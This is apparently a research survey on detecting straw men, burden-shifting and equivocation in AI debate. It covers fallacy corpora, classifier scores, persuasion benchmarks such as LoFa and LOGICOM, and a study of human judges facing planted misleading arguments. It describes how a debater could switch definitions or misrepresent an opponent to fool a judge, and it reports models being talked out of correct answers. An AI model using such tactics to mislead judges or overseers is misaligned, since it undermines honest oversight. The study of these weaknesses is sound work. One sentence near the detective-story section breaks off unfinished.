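Starting each round from an exact, numbered copy of a subclaim, like the copies in OpenAI's rules, would restore the restriction that the theorems rely on, but it would not stop Alice from misreporting herself. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each looks true but the argument is invalid. Suppose Alice wants to show that n³ − 4n is divisible by 48 for every whole number n. She claims that this holds for all "admissible" numbers, and that every whole number is admissible. If "admissible" means even in the first claim and whole in the second, both claims are true but her conclusion is false. A judge who sees only one of the claims will accept it. Cross-examining an earlier copy of Alice about the word could expose the switch, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination.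 Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two.

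## Annotated fallacy corpora and the classifiers tested on them

A program that detects straw men needs labelled examples to learn from, and even a language model that works without such training needs them for testing. Researchers have published several collections of labelled fallacies (corpora), but these contain very few straw men. Most of the texts are news articles, social media posts and textbook examples, because their collectors wanted to study propaganda, misinformation or bad reasoning in general.

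### Fifteen straw men in 451 articles

Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professional annotators mark 18 persuasion techniques in 451 articles, most of them from outlets with a reputation for propaganda. The annotators marked 7,485 passages, of which 2,547 were loaded language and 15 were straw men.

The team used the usual definition of a straw man, but included only techniques that a reader can judge from the article alone. They left out card stacking, for example, because judging it requires outside sources. Judging a straw man often requires them too, since the opponent's own words may have appeared elsewhere. Part of the reason straw men were rare may be that annotators could recognise one only when the article also reported what the opponent had said.

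The corpus's example fits this explanation. Someone called Allen has advised readers to take a claim "seriously, but with a large grain of salt", and the writer comments that this is a nuanced way of saying "Don't believe it". A reader can compare the two versions because the text includes both. If the writer had reported only that Allen told people not to believe the claim, the sentence would have looked like ordinary news.

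SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language problem, used an extended version of this corpus for one of its tasks. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, describe this version, which has 536 articles and 8,981 marked passages. They merged straw men with two other rare techniques, whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy) and the red herring (bringing in irrelevant material), because all three draw attention away from the actual argument.

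The label that merges whataboutism, straw man and red herring is nearly useless for finding straw men. The 2019 counts had 76 examples of whataboutism, 48 of red herring and 15 of straw man, so only 11 per cent of the merged class were straw men. A classifier that found every whataboutism and red herring, with no false positives, but missed every straw man would still have an F1 of 0.94 on the merged class.

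Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on seven corpora in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, and their counts show how little data there is elsewhere.

| Corpus | Source of the text | Types of fallacy | Straw men in the test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | Education websites | 13 | 21 of 300 |
| COVID-19 | News and social media posts about the pandemic | 9 | 5 of 154 |
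| MAFALDA | Earlier fallacy datasets, relabelled | 23 | 2 of 200 |
| ElecDeb60to20 | US presidential election debates | 5 | No such label |

The COVID-19 figures come from a small public sample because the full corpus had become proprietary. For MAFALDA, Pan and colleagues kept only the most frequent fallacy in each example, which may have excluded a few straw men.

The election debates are the closest of these to AI debate, since two people argue against each other in front of an audience that will choose between them. But the corpus has no straw-man label, and well over half of the test items are appeals to emotion.

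A newer corpus has more straw men, though still few. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) describes a corpus of 1,266 news articles about two major events in India, with 3,922 passages marked for 20 techniques. Of these passages, 72 are straw men, just under 2 per cent.

### Dodging and the burden of proof

Of the seven corpora that Pan and colleagues used, only the COVID-19 corpus has a label for evading the burden of proof, with 14 examples in the public sample. The label covers claims made without evidence, as if they were self-evident. This corresponds to one of the four ways of breaking the burden-of-proof rule in pragma-dialectics. The label doesn't cover the most direct way, telling the other party to prove the opposite.

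The label also doesn't fit the rule well, because usually nobody has asked the author of a news item or a post to defend anything. An unsupported sentence in a newspaper may be poor journalism without being an evasion. In a debate, the same sentence would break the rule if a debater gave it in reply to "why?".

Some relevant examples probably appear under other labels. The 2019 propaganda corpus has 95 "thought-terminating clichés", such as "it's common sense". Saying this in reply to a challenge would be a textbook way of treating a standpoint as self-evident. A red herring is an evasion if it replaces an answer the speaker owed. Annotators could relabel these passages, but only where the text shows what the speaker was replying to.

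Political interviews are a better source of evasions because each answer comes with its question. The dataset *I Never Said That* (2024), the basis for a SemEval-2026 task, labels question-and-answer pairs from such interviews by how clearly the answer gives the requested information and, if it doesn't, what kind of evasion the politician used. This is close to what a checker of AI debates needs, but a clarity label doesn't show whether the speaker was obliged to answer.

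### How often annotators agree

Da San Martino's team first tried crowdsourcing and found that the average annotator was unlikely to call a text propaganda if they agreed with its message. A judge in an AI debate may likewise be more forgiving of a straw man from the side they already favour.

The professionals did not agree much at first either. The team measured agreement with a coefficient called gamma, which is 1 when annotators mark the same passages with the same labels. Two pairs of annotators, working separately, scored 0.24 and 0.28. Each pair then discussed its choices with a third person, and the annotators' original labels scored between 0.39 and 0.74 against the final version.

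Most of the disagreement came from one annotator missing a passage, rather than from two annotators giving it different labels. Of the 11,122 passages that only one person had marked, 53 per cent were kept after the discussion. A single careful reader therefore overlooks a lot, and some of a detector's apparent false alarms may be real cases that the annotators missed.

The Indian corpus has an agreement score of 0.63, on a different measure based on how much the marked passages overlap. The annotators calculated it from 20 articles containing 46 passages, deliberately including ambiguous ones. At the corpus's overall rate, 46 passages would contain about one straw man. The score is respectable for a hard sample, but it is almost no evidence of whether people agree on straw men.

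### What the classifiers scored

In the 2020 SemEval task, systems had to name the technique used in passages that annotators had already marked. The winning system had an overall F1 of 0.62 but only 0.25 on the class that included straw men. Three of the top eight systems scored zero on that class. In a separate contest to find the marked passages, the best F1 was 0.52. A working detector would have to both find and classify passages, so the errors from the two steps would add up.

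By 2024, researchers could ask a general-purpose language model to identify fallacies instead of training a classifier. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches, using T5, an older language model, for the trained classifiers. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach.

| Corpus | GPT-4, without training | T5, trained on the same corpus | T5, trained only on other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
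| LOGIC | 0.51 | 0.65 | not tested |
| ElecDeb60to20 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| MAFALDA | 0.53 | not tested | 0.36 |
| COVID-19 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.15 |

The drop between the last two columns matters most for AI debate. A classifier trained on election debates did fairly well on other election debates, but one trained without any did much worse on them. Arguments between language models about proofs or software would be unfamiliar text for every classifier in the table.

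GPT-4 performed better on unfamiliar text, but it labeled most of the COVID-19 examples non-fallacious. It also overused the label "hasty generalization". When it was asked to define this fallacy, its definition ("insufficient or biased evidence") was broad enough to fit many of the others.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 46 tasks involving arguments, including fallacy detection on LOGIC and on the election debates. Of the three open models with published scores for each task, Llama 3.3 did best on LOGIC, with a macro-F1 of 0.51, the same as GPT-4 two years earlier. On the election debates, the best score was 0.13.

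That low score is partly due to a harder test. Pan and colleagues gave the models the fallacious passage, whereas Ajjour and colleagues made the models find it and counted a passage as correct only if it matched the annotators' version word for word.

Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their scores. Llama's score on LOGIC fell from 0.48 to 0.30, partly because it didn't always give its answer in the required form. In 78 per cent of the reasoning tasks, Qwen3-32B reached its output limit before answering and received a random label.

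One of Qwen's failures involved the straw man, which LOGIC calls the "fallacy of extension". A student tells a professor that he deserves an A because he studied during his grandmother's funeral and turned down a heart transplant. The correct label, appeal to emotion, appeared early in Qwen's reasoning. The reasoning then turned to the fallacy of extension because the student was exaggerating, which is common in straw men. A straw man also requires an opponent, and the reasoning did identify that the student was exaggerating his own actions and not an opponent's position, but Qwen ran out of space before settling on a label.

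GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the benchmark, averaged 0.56 on the five reasoning tasks, against 0.53 for Llama 3.3. All the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a new detector could achieve.

A bigger problem is that these averages are a poor measure of how well a model of any ability recognises straw men. LOGIC has 13 labels, so the straw-man label can contribute at most 0.08 to the macro-F1, and a model that scores 0.51 might recognise every straw man or none.

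Even a separate score for straw men would be imprecise with so few examples. If a classifier found 14 of the 21 straw men in LOGIC's test set, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 83 per cent. On MAFALDA's two straw men, it could only score 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

### The same reply with and without the opponent's turn

Suppose a corpus contains this sentence, with nothing before it: "You're wrong, because n³ − 4n equals 15 when n = 3, and 15 isn't divisible by 48." The arithmetic is right, but whether the sentence is a straw man depends entirely on what the opponent said.

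| What the opponent said | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "The expression is divisible by 48 for every even n." | Straw man |
| "The expression is divisible by 48 for every whole number n." | Fair refutation |
| "So the expression is always divisible by 48", having said three turns earlier that n is even | Straw man |

A classifier that gets only the reply has to give the same answer in all three cases. If half of these replies in a test set were straw men and half were fair, no such classifier could label more than half of them correctly. Adding the previous turn isn't always enough. In the third case, the classifier needs the opponent's whole record, or a commitment store that preserves the restriction to even numbers.

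A classifier could still do well on a corpus of isolated sentences by learning what straw men tend to sound like, using clues such as the phrase "so you're saying that" or a ridiculous claim. But honest debaters use such phrases too, and a convincing straw man needn't sound ridiculous.

MAFALDA's formal definition of a straw man explicitly requires the opponent's original claim. When Pan and colleagues gave models such formal definitions for all the fallacies in the corpus, GPT-4's macro-F1 rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. A better definition can't help a model detect a straw man if the text omits the original claim.

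Other fallacies raise the same problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, observe that fallacies often depend on unstated assumptions. In their example, a speaker calls a candidate unfit for office because of a friend's scandals. The strength of this argument depends on how much the friend influences the candidate, which isn't clear from the sentence. Pan and colleagues likewise attribute some of the models' errors to missing context. For the propaganda corpus, they supplied the four sentences on either side of each marked one, but an opponent's original statement could easily be further away or in another publication.

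Burden-shifting has the same difficulty, as Bob's reply to the judge showed.

Straw men should be easier to detect in AI debate than in news, because the transcript contains everything both sides said. A corpus for training a detector could include each attack twice, once with a full record of the opponent's statements that makes it a straw man and once with a record that makes it fair. A classifier could then succeed only by comparing the attack with the record. Someone would have to write or collect these pairs, but they could produce as many straw men as they liked instead of searching for them in the news.

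### Debate styles written to order

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) generated debate arguments on demand using DebateMix, a set of 978 debate questions that a model can be told to answer in any of ten styles. The styles include straw man and burden-shifting, so the dataset has both labels. It was created to study steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

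The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise the style from the model's activations, and describe its accuracy on their datasets as high. This is less impressive than recognising a straw man in a real debate, because DebateMix is an easier test. There is no opponent, so the model makes up a position and attributes it to an imaginary one. The instructions also supply stock phrases for the model to use, such as "Essentially, what you're saying is" for a straw man and "Can you definitively prove that isn't the case?" for burden-shifting.

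The published examples follow these suggestions closely. In one burden-shifting answer, the model begins by saying that it would like to shift the burden of proof. Searching for a few phrases would catch many of these answers without examining activations. The model had been told which style to use, so its activations could also contain traces of that instruction.

Sometimes the label doesn't fit the answer. When the model was asked whether parents should share responsibility for children equally, it produced a "straw man" in which the other side wants parents to be treated as equals in childcare, which is a fairly accurate summary of the position. The label records what the model was told to do, and no annotator had to check whether it had misrepresented anybody.

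The steering results suggest that it may be harder to steer a model away from the straw man than from burden-shifting. The researchers used the network to push Llama 3.2, a small model, away from each style in turn. A second model rated the change on a scale from 0 to 1, taking into account how often the steering worked and how strong its effect was. Their method scored 0.68 for burden-shifting but only 0.10 for the straw man, the lowest of the ten styles. A simpler steering method scored 0.25 for the straw man, also its lowest score.

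These are not detection scores. They may mean that the network learned the straw-man style badly, or that the rating model could not tell whether a straw man was gone because it had no opponent's statement to compare with the answer.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a reasonably good detector catches 80 per cent of straw men and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common straw men are.

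The 2019 propaganda corpus has 21,230 sentences and 15 straw men. If each straw man takes up one sentence, the detector finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 21,215 sentences, or about 1,061, so only about one flag in 90 is correct.

In general, let p be the share of turns that contain a straw man, r the share of straw men that the detector catches, and f the share of clean turns that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real, known as the precision, is then

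rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The following table applies this formula to 1,000 turns, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05.

| How common straw men are | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all turns | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| One turn in 10 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| One turn in 50 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| As in the news corpus | fewer than 1 | 50 | 1% |

Every row describes the same detector, which would have an F1 of 0.86 on a test set with equal numbers of straw men and clean turns, but 0.02 on the news corpus. A published F1 therefore means little for AI debate unless the test set has about the same proportion of straw men as the debates.

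Straw men may well be more common in AI debate than in the news, especially if they help debaters win. But if training deducts points for every flag, the deductions become less accurate as they make straw men rarer. If debaters start out using a straw man in one turn out of ten, about two thirds of the deductions are deserved. If the rate falls to one in 50, three quarters of the deductions punish debaters who did nothing wrong.

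It would also be hard on honest debaters in long debates. If each turn has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a debater who never misrepresents anyone has a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in ten turns. Debaters could most easily avoid flags by never restating the opponent's position, which would make the debate harder for the judge to follow.

When straw men are rare, reducing false alarms makes a classifier's flags more reliable than catching a few extra straw men would. Suppose one turn in 50 contains a straw man, and a classifier detects 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other turns. About 25 per cent of its flags are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent increases that share only to 29 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent increases it to 62 per cent.

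The existing corpora can't show whether a detector has reached that level. Every item in LOGIC's test set is a fallacy, so a classifier tested on it never has to decide that an argument is sound. The public COVID-19 sample has 62 examples without a fallacy. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 turns without a fallacy and no false alarms on any of them. The turns would preferably come from real AI debates and include plenty of blunt but fair criticism.

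A second check could remove many of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates checked the 65 flagged turns in the one-in-50 case, it would flag about 13 of the 16 real straw men again, but only two or three of the 49 false alarms. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated errors, which is optimistic because both could easily mistake a loose but fair paraphrase for a straw man. A person could do the second check instead, with the opponent's exact words beside each flagged attack. Reading 65 turns is much less work than reading 1,000, and no debater would lose points because of the detector alone.

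## The LoFa benchmark: whether models resist a straw man

A model that can name a fallacy may still be persuaded by it. In one test conversation, a persuader tried to convince Llama 3.1 70B that Brazil, not Qatar, was hosting the 2022 World Cup by arguing that "hosting" could mean supplying the players or the television coverage. The model described the trick fairly well, calling the persuader "a master of semantic pivots", but then changed its answer to Brazil.

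This weakness matters in AI debate, where the judge has to reach the right verdict after hearing the fallacy, but a test of how well models classify fallacies would miss it. The conversation comes from LoFa (short for "logical fallacy"), a benchmark that *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced to measure whether models stick to a correct answer. LoFa scores straw men separately from nine other fallacies.

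### What a model has to get past

LoFa has 1,952 factual questions, each with a right answer and a chosen wrong one. Nearly every question has ten arguments for the wrong answer, one for each type of fallacy, for a total of 19,492. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, invented false "facts" to support each wrong answer, mixed them with true facts from Wikipedia, and wrote each argument in three parts. It also checked that each argument contained the intended fallacy, and its checks agreed with those of a five-person panel more than 95 per cent of the time.

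The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test ends.
2. The persuader states the false claim with no argument. If the model accepts it, the test ends.
3. The persuader presents the first part of the argument, and the model replies and answers the question again. Unless it has switched to the wrong answer, the second part follows, and then the third.

The first two steps remove questions that the model couldn't answer and questions on which it would give in to a simple contradiction.

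The resistance score, LFR@k, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model has not chosen a wrong answer after k parts of the argument. If V is the number of questions that pass the first two steps, and W is the number of those that the model then gets wrong, then

LFR@k = (V − W) / V.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts the bare false claim on 20 of those 80, so V is 60. It then abandons its correct answer on 6 questions after the first part of the argument, 5 more after the second and 4 more after the third. Its LFR@1 is 54/60, or 90 per cent, and its LFR@3 is 45/60, or 75 per cent.

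The formula counts "don't know" as resistance. If the model says "don't know" on 9 of those 45 questions, it keeps the right answer on only 36 of the 60, or 60 per cent. GPT-3.5 answered "don't know" for two rounds of a conversation about learning styles before it chose a wrong answer, and the formula counts both rounds as resistance. In AI debate, an honest debater who had convinced the judge could fail to win if a straw man then left the judge undecided.

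Scores for different models also cover different questions. A model that is easily misled often fails the second step, so its score covers only the questions on which it was hardest to mislead. This probably makes weaker models look better than they are.

### Straw men beside the other fallacies

The table gives LFR@3 as a percentage for one of LoFa's two sets of questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Equivocation means using a word in two senses within one argument, and circular reasoning means assuming the conclusion.

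| Model | Straw man | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Red herring | Circular reasoning | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 14.9 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 7.8 | 67.3 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.3 | 19.3 | 81.1 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.9 | 48.9 | 22.5 | 65.1 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 39.2 | 85.1 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
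| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 90.4 |

On these questions, the straw man was the second most effective of the ten fallacies against every model, behind equivocation for the Llama models and appeals to authority for the other three.

The results vary a lot between question sets. GPT-4's straw-man score was 61.5 per cent on this set but 83.1 on the other set from the same source. On yes-or-no questions it scored 91.0, ahead of DeepSeek-V3's 73.9. Averaged over all four sets, straw-man scores range from 43.6 per cent for the smallest Llama to 85.5 for DeepSeek-V3.

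Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance consistently improves with model size. The Llama models' average over all ten fallacies did rise with size, but their straw-man average barely changed between the 8B model (43.6 per cent) and the 70B model (45.4 per cent). The largest model averaged 57.0 per cent. On the yes-or-no questions, the 70B model did worse than the 8B one. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) also casts doubt on size as a defence. In its persuasion tests, a small Qwen 2.5 model had an average robustness of 49.3 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for a version ten times larger.

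The choice of persuader matters at least as much. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4's own straw-man score on the questions in the table rose from 61.5 to 82.1 per cent, and the smallest Llama's score doubled. The change made little difference on the yes-or-no questions. A debater trained to win could well be more persuasive than either persuader, and these scores would then be too optimistic.

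Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its straw-man score by about 13 points, the largest gain for any of the ten fallacies. Its score against appeals to authority fell by about two points. The straw-man gain is encouraging but hard to explain, because the published prompt also includes an instruction to choose an option without explanation.

### Is there an opponent to misrepresent?

It is doubtful that LoFa's straw men fit Walton and Macagno's definition, which requires an opponent whose real position differs from the one attacked. LoFa's checking guidelines instead require an argument that misrepresents "the correct scientific principle" and attacks the distorted version.

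The model has just taken a position by answering the question. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the arguments in advance, so they can't distort anything the model said. They attack unnamed people who hold the correct view, which is closer to the hollow man.

In the published example, the question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust, and the right answer is oxygen. The first part of the argument is that oxygen's "proponents" rely on the oxygen in water and air. This is a distortion, because the correct answer rests on oxygen bound in rock. The second part contains the accurate figure for oxygen, 46 per cent of the crust by weight, and the objection that weight is a misleading measure. The objection is poor, but it doesn't misrepresent anyone. The third part is that oxygen bound in compounds shouldn't count, which is almost the same as LoFa's example of equivocation. Some of the low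 straw-man scores may therefore reflect models' trouble with shifting definitions.

LoFa also puts the model in a different role from a debate judge. The model can resist just by remembering that the answer is oxygen, without noticing that anyone has been misrepresented. A judge has to notice the misrepresentation itself, such as when Bob drops the word "even" from Alice's claim.

A model could score 100 per cent by ignoring everything the persuader said. Such a model would be a useless judge, because it would ignore fair refutations too. LoFa can't detect this, since it includes no good arguments against wrong answers.

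### Invented evidence and repeated pressure

The forged facts make a low score hard to interpret. In the oxygen example, the invented evidence includes a "Granite Analysis Project" that supposedly found that silicon makes up 55.4 per cent of the crust. A model that changes its answer because of this study may have reasoned sensibly from false evidence. The second step doesn't control for this, because its bare claim comes with no such evidence.

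The problem is probably worst for appeals to authority, which consist largely of invented experts and institutions. The straw man about oxygen uses hardly any forged facts, but DeepSeek-R1 could draw on them for every argument, and one example can't show how often it did.

Persistence may also explain some of the changed answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4 to 11 per cent of their answers, and that false counter-claims raised this to between 15 and 34 per cent. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. A plain false statement swayed them 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 45 per cent for an appeal to authority.

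LoFa removes the questions on which a single bare claim persuades the model, but it doesn't test the effect of repeating that claim three more times. In the published conversations, each part of the argument ends by insisting that the model must accept the false answer. To isolate the effect of the straw man, researchers would need to compare the straw man with bare repetition and with an argument that used the same forged facts but represented the correct view fairly.

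### LOGICOM's live debates

An earlier benchmark, LOGICOM, included a similar comparison. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 try to persuade GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 of 200 claims about contested topics, such as whether declawing cats should be illegal. The persuader argued alone, with a helper that rewrote its arguments to include fallacies, or with a helper that kept them fair. Each debate lasted at most ten rounds, and the team ran every claim three times in each condition.

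GPT-3.5 accepted 37 per cent of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29 per cent when it argued alone. For GPT-4, the figures were 67 and 37 per cent. The paper's abstract says that fallacies convinced the two models 41 and 69 per cent more often, but the increases calculated from these averages are 28 and 81 per cent.

The comparison with the fair helper shows that extra help alone doesn't explain the difference. On average, GPT-4 accepted 28 per cent of the claims with the fallacious helper but not with the fair one, and less than 1 per cent with the fair helper but not with the fallacious one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 18 per cent against 11 per cent.

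The persuader in LOGICOM also responded to what its opponent had just said, so it could commit a real straw man. However, the helper chose freely from a list of fallacies, and Payandeh and colleagues didn't score each fallacy separately. The list included false information, so this experiment, too, mixed bad reasoning with invented facts. Because the topics had no right answers, a model that changed its mind had not necessarily made a mistake. Shen and colleagues built LoFa around factual questions to avoid that last problem.

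### Evidence from 2026 models

Shen and colleagues ran their tests between May and July 2025, on models that were already getting old. No one appears to have published LoFa results for a model from 2026, so we can't judge from the scores how well current models resist straw men.

The nearest recent evidence is *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which uses engineering problems about the forces in structures. A model sees a student's correct solution and a question in which the student insists it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5 per cent of the correct solutions, GPT-6 Astra 96.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5. The benchmark also measures how often a model rejected a correct solution to a problem it had solved itself, which is close to LFR. The rate for the proprietary models was 12.4 per cent overall, ranging from 1.6 for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

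The best models of late 2026 therefore rarely give up a correct answer just because someone says it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* doesn't test whether they keep the answer when someone also gives a reason to change it, as a straw man does.

Models have done much worse on matters of opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. The median rate was 50.0 per cent when the user asked directly for the model's view and 78.9 per cent when the user argued with it. Only Kimi K2 became less sycophantic in an argument. As in LOGICOM, agreeing with the user on these topics isn't necessarily a mistake.

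A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The eight reliable tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Part of the disagreement between tests arose because models differed in which tasks they refused. These tests measured persuasiveness, so they are only indirect evidence about resistance, but the results are a good reason not to treat a LoFa score as a general measure of a model's judgement.

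### Simulated justices and planted errors

A judge who keeps the right answer may still fail to object to an evasive argument. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would object when playing US Supreme Court justices in moot courts, which are practice hearings for lawyers.

For each of the 176 cases in the error-catching test, GPT-4o wrote a justice's question and an advocate's reply containing a deliberate error. The cases covered ten types of error, and the team reviewed them all. The model under test then responded as the justice, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the response challenged the advocate's specific error.

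Two of the ten types resemble the moves at issue in AI debate. In "ignoring the justice", the advocate talks about something else, as Alice did when Bob asked whether her proof relied on the lemma. In "misstating the justice", the advocate changes the question and answers the new version. Alice would have done this if she had replied that the lemma was true. Like a straw man, this distorts what the other person said, but the advocate does it to avoid a question rather than to refute a position.

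The best models caught more than 80 per cent of the errors for seven of the ten types. All of them struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples. If those are two of the three types below 80 per cent, the best models must have scored above it on at least one of the two dodges. This is better than the classification scores on fallacy corpora would suggest, probably in part because the transcript includes the justice's question.

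The result is still imprecise because there were only about 18 cases of each type. A model that caught 15 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 61 to 94 per cent. Every reply in the test contained an error, so the catch rates don't show how often a model would object to a sound answer. Models did better when prompted to call out even the smallest logical errors, but that instruction might also produce more false alarms.

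The models acting as justices did much worse in a separate test, where the advocate conceded the main argument or started arguing for the other side. They challenged this less than 10 per cent of the time. A commitment store would make such a reversal easy to spot.

The grading may have been too strict, though. In one published example of a failure, the simulated justice restates the position that the advocate had held "until a moment ago" and asks whether the advocate still holds it. Many readers would say that this justice had noticed. Qwen3-32B, the grader, was the most accurate of four candidates on 144 human-labelled examples, but it was also one of the models under test.

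## The 2026 detective-story study: human judges and planted fallacies

People can also fail to notice that an argument is bad, or notice and still be swayed by it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how misleading arguments affect human judges. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, rewrote one side's arguments to be misleading, and collected verdicts from 369 people, who each judged one debate.

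In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One debater correctly accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. In each story, the wrong suspect was the innocent character whom readers of the mystery website had found most suspicious. The judges saw only the debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they chose the right side.

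### Rewriting each side in turn

Each debate had six turns. Both sides retold the facts that favoured them, then made their accusations, then answered each other. The team wrote one plain debate for each story and 16 manipulated ones, or 68 debates in all. To make a manipulated debate, a model rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early fact and measures everything else against it.
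- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on one of seven fallacies, including the straw man.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
- **Length:** the debater adds a second reason, with facts to support it.

The story's evidence and the other side's turns stayed the same.

The team rewrote the correct side in half of the manipulated debates and the wrong side in the other half, which helps distinguish persuasion from confusion. If they had rewritten only the wrong side and judges had made more mistakes, the new arguments might have persuaded the judges or confused them into guessing. Persuasion would shift verdicts towards the rewritten side whether it was right or wrong, while confusion would shift them towards an even split.

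The design also caught an effect that a simple count of correct verdicts would have missed. By my calculation from the published figures

Judges were right about 51 per cent of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates. The manipulations helped the correct side about as often as the wrong one, so their effects on accuracy cancelled out.

### A shift of 8.6 points

Judges chose the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when that speaker made the misleading arguments, and 50 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the side making the misleading arguments was half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

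| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | p | Identified the side | Identified the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | .105 | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | .201 | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | .201 | 28% | 8% |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | .052 | 35% | 21% |

The interval for fallacies runs from −3.9 to 18.0 points, which includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that fallacies affected verdicts, though a large effect is still possible. None of the other three manipulations was significant on its own either, and the differences between them could easily be chance (p = .956).

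The largest estimate is also the hardest to call a bias, because in the long versions the debater gave the judge a second reason and more facts, and a sensible judge might give weight to both.

In the plain debates, 71 per cent of judges chose the first speaker, so misleading arguments gave first speakers no visible advantage. With such arguments, second speakers' share rose from 29 to 50 per cent. The formula behind the 8.6 points assumes that first and second speakers gain equally. The imbalance may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates and each story had only one such debate. If it is real, misleading arguments mainly help whoever speaks last.

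Four stories are also a small sample for general conclusions. The statistical model treats every verdict as independent, although many judges read the same debate, so the interval doesn't account for differences between stories. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but that debater always spoke first in the same two of the four stories, which may have been easier.

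### Noticing, and what it was worth

After giving their verdicts, participants rated how noticeable any biased arguing had been. Of those who had judged a manipulated debate, 55 per cent reported some, but so did 49 per cent of those who had judged a plain one. When the team asked for details, 30 per cent of the first group identified the manipulated side and 11 per cent identified the type of manipulation.

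Luck could explain much of the 30 per cent. If everyone who reported bias had picked a side by tossing a coin, about 28 per cent would have been right. But participants could also answer "both", "neither" or "not sure", so those who picked a side may have done better than chance.

The finding that 8 per cent of participants identified fallacies is a poor measure of how many people can recognise a straw man, because participants counted as noticing a fallacy only if they chose the description "uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern". Someone who saw a debater misquote the opponent might well not have realised that this description applied.

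People who identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else (p = .014). Noticing the manipulation may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it. But people were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Noticing didn't make judges more accurate, either. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52 per cent of the time, and the others 51 per cent. The manipulated side was right in half the debates, so always rejecting that side for arguing badly would have led to the wrong answer half the time. A judge who catches a straw man should therefore disregard the attack built on it but still weigh the rest of that debater's case.

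Judges who said they were familiar with the kind of manipulation in their debate followed the manipulated side as often as other judges did. Similarly, according to Menzner and Leidner (2026) in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, research on training people to spot propaganda has found that the training works best at improving recognition, which is correlated with resistance but doesn't guarantee it.

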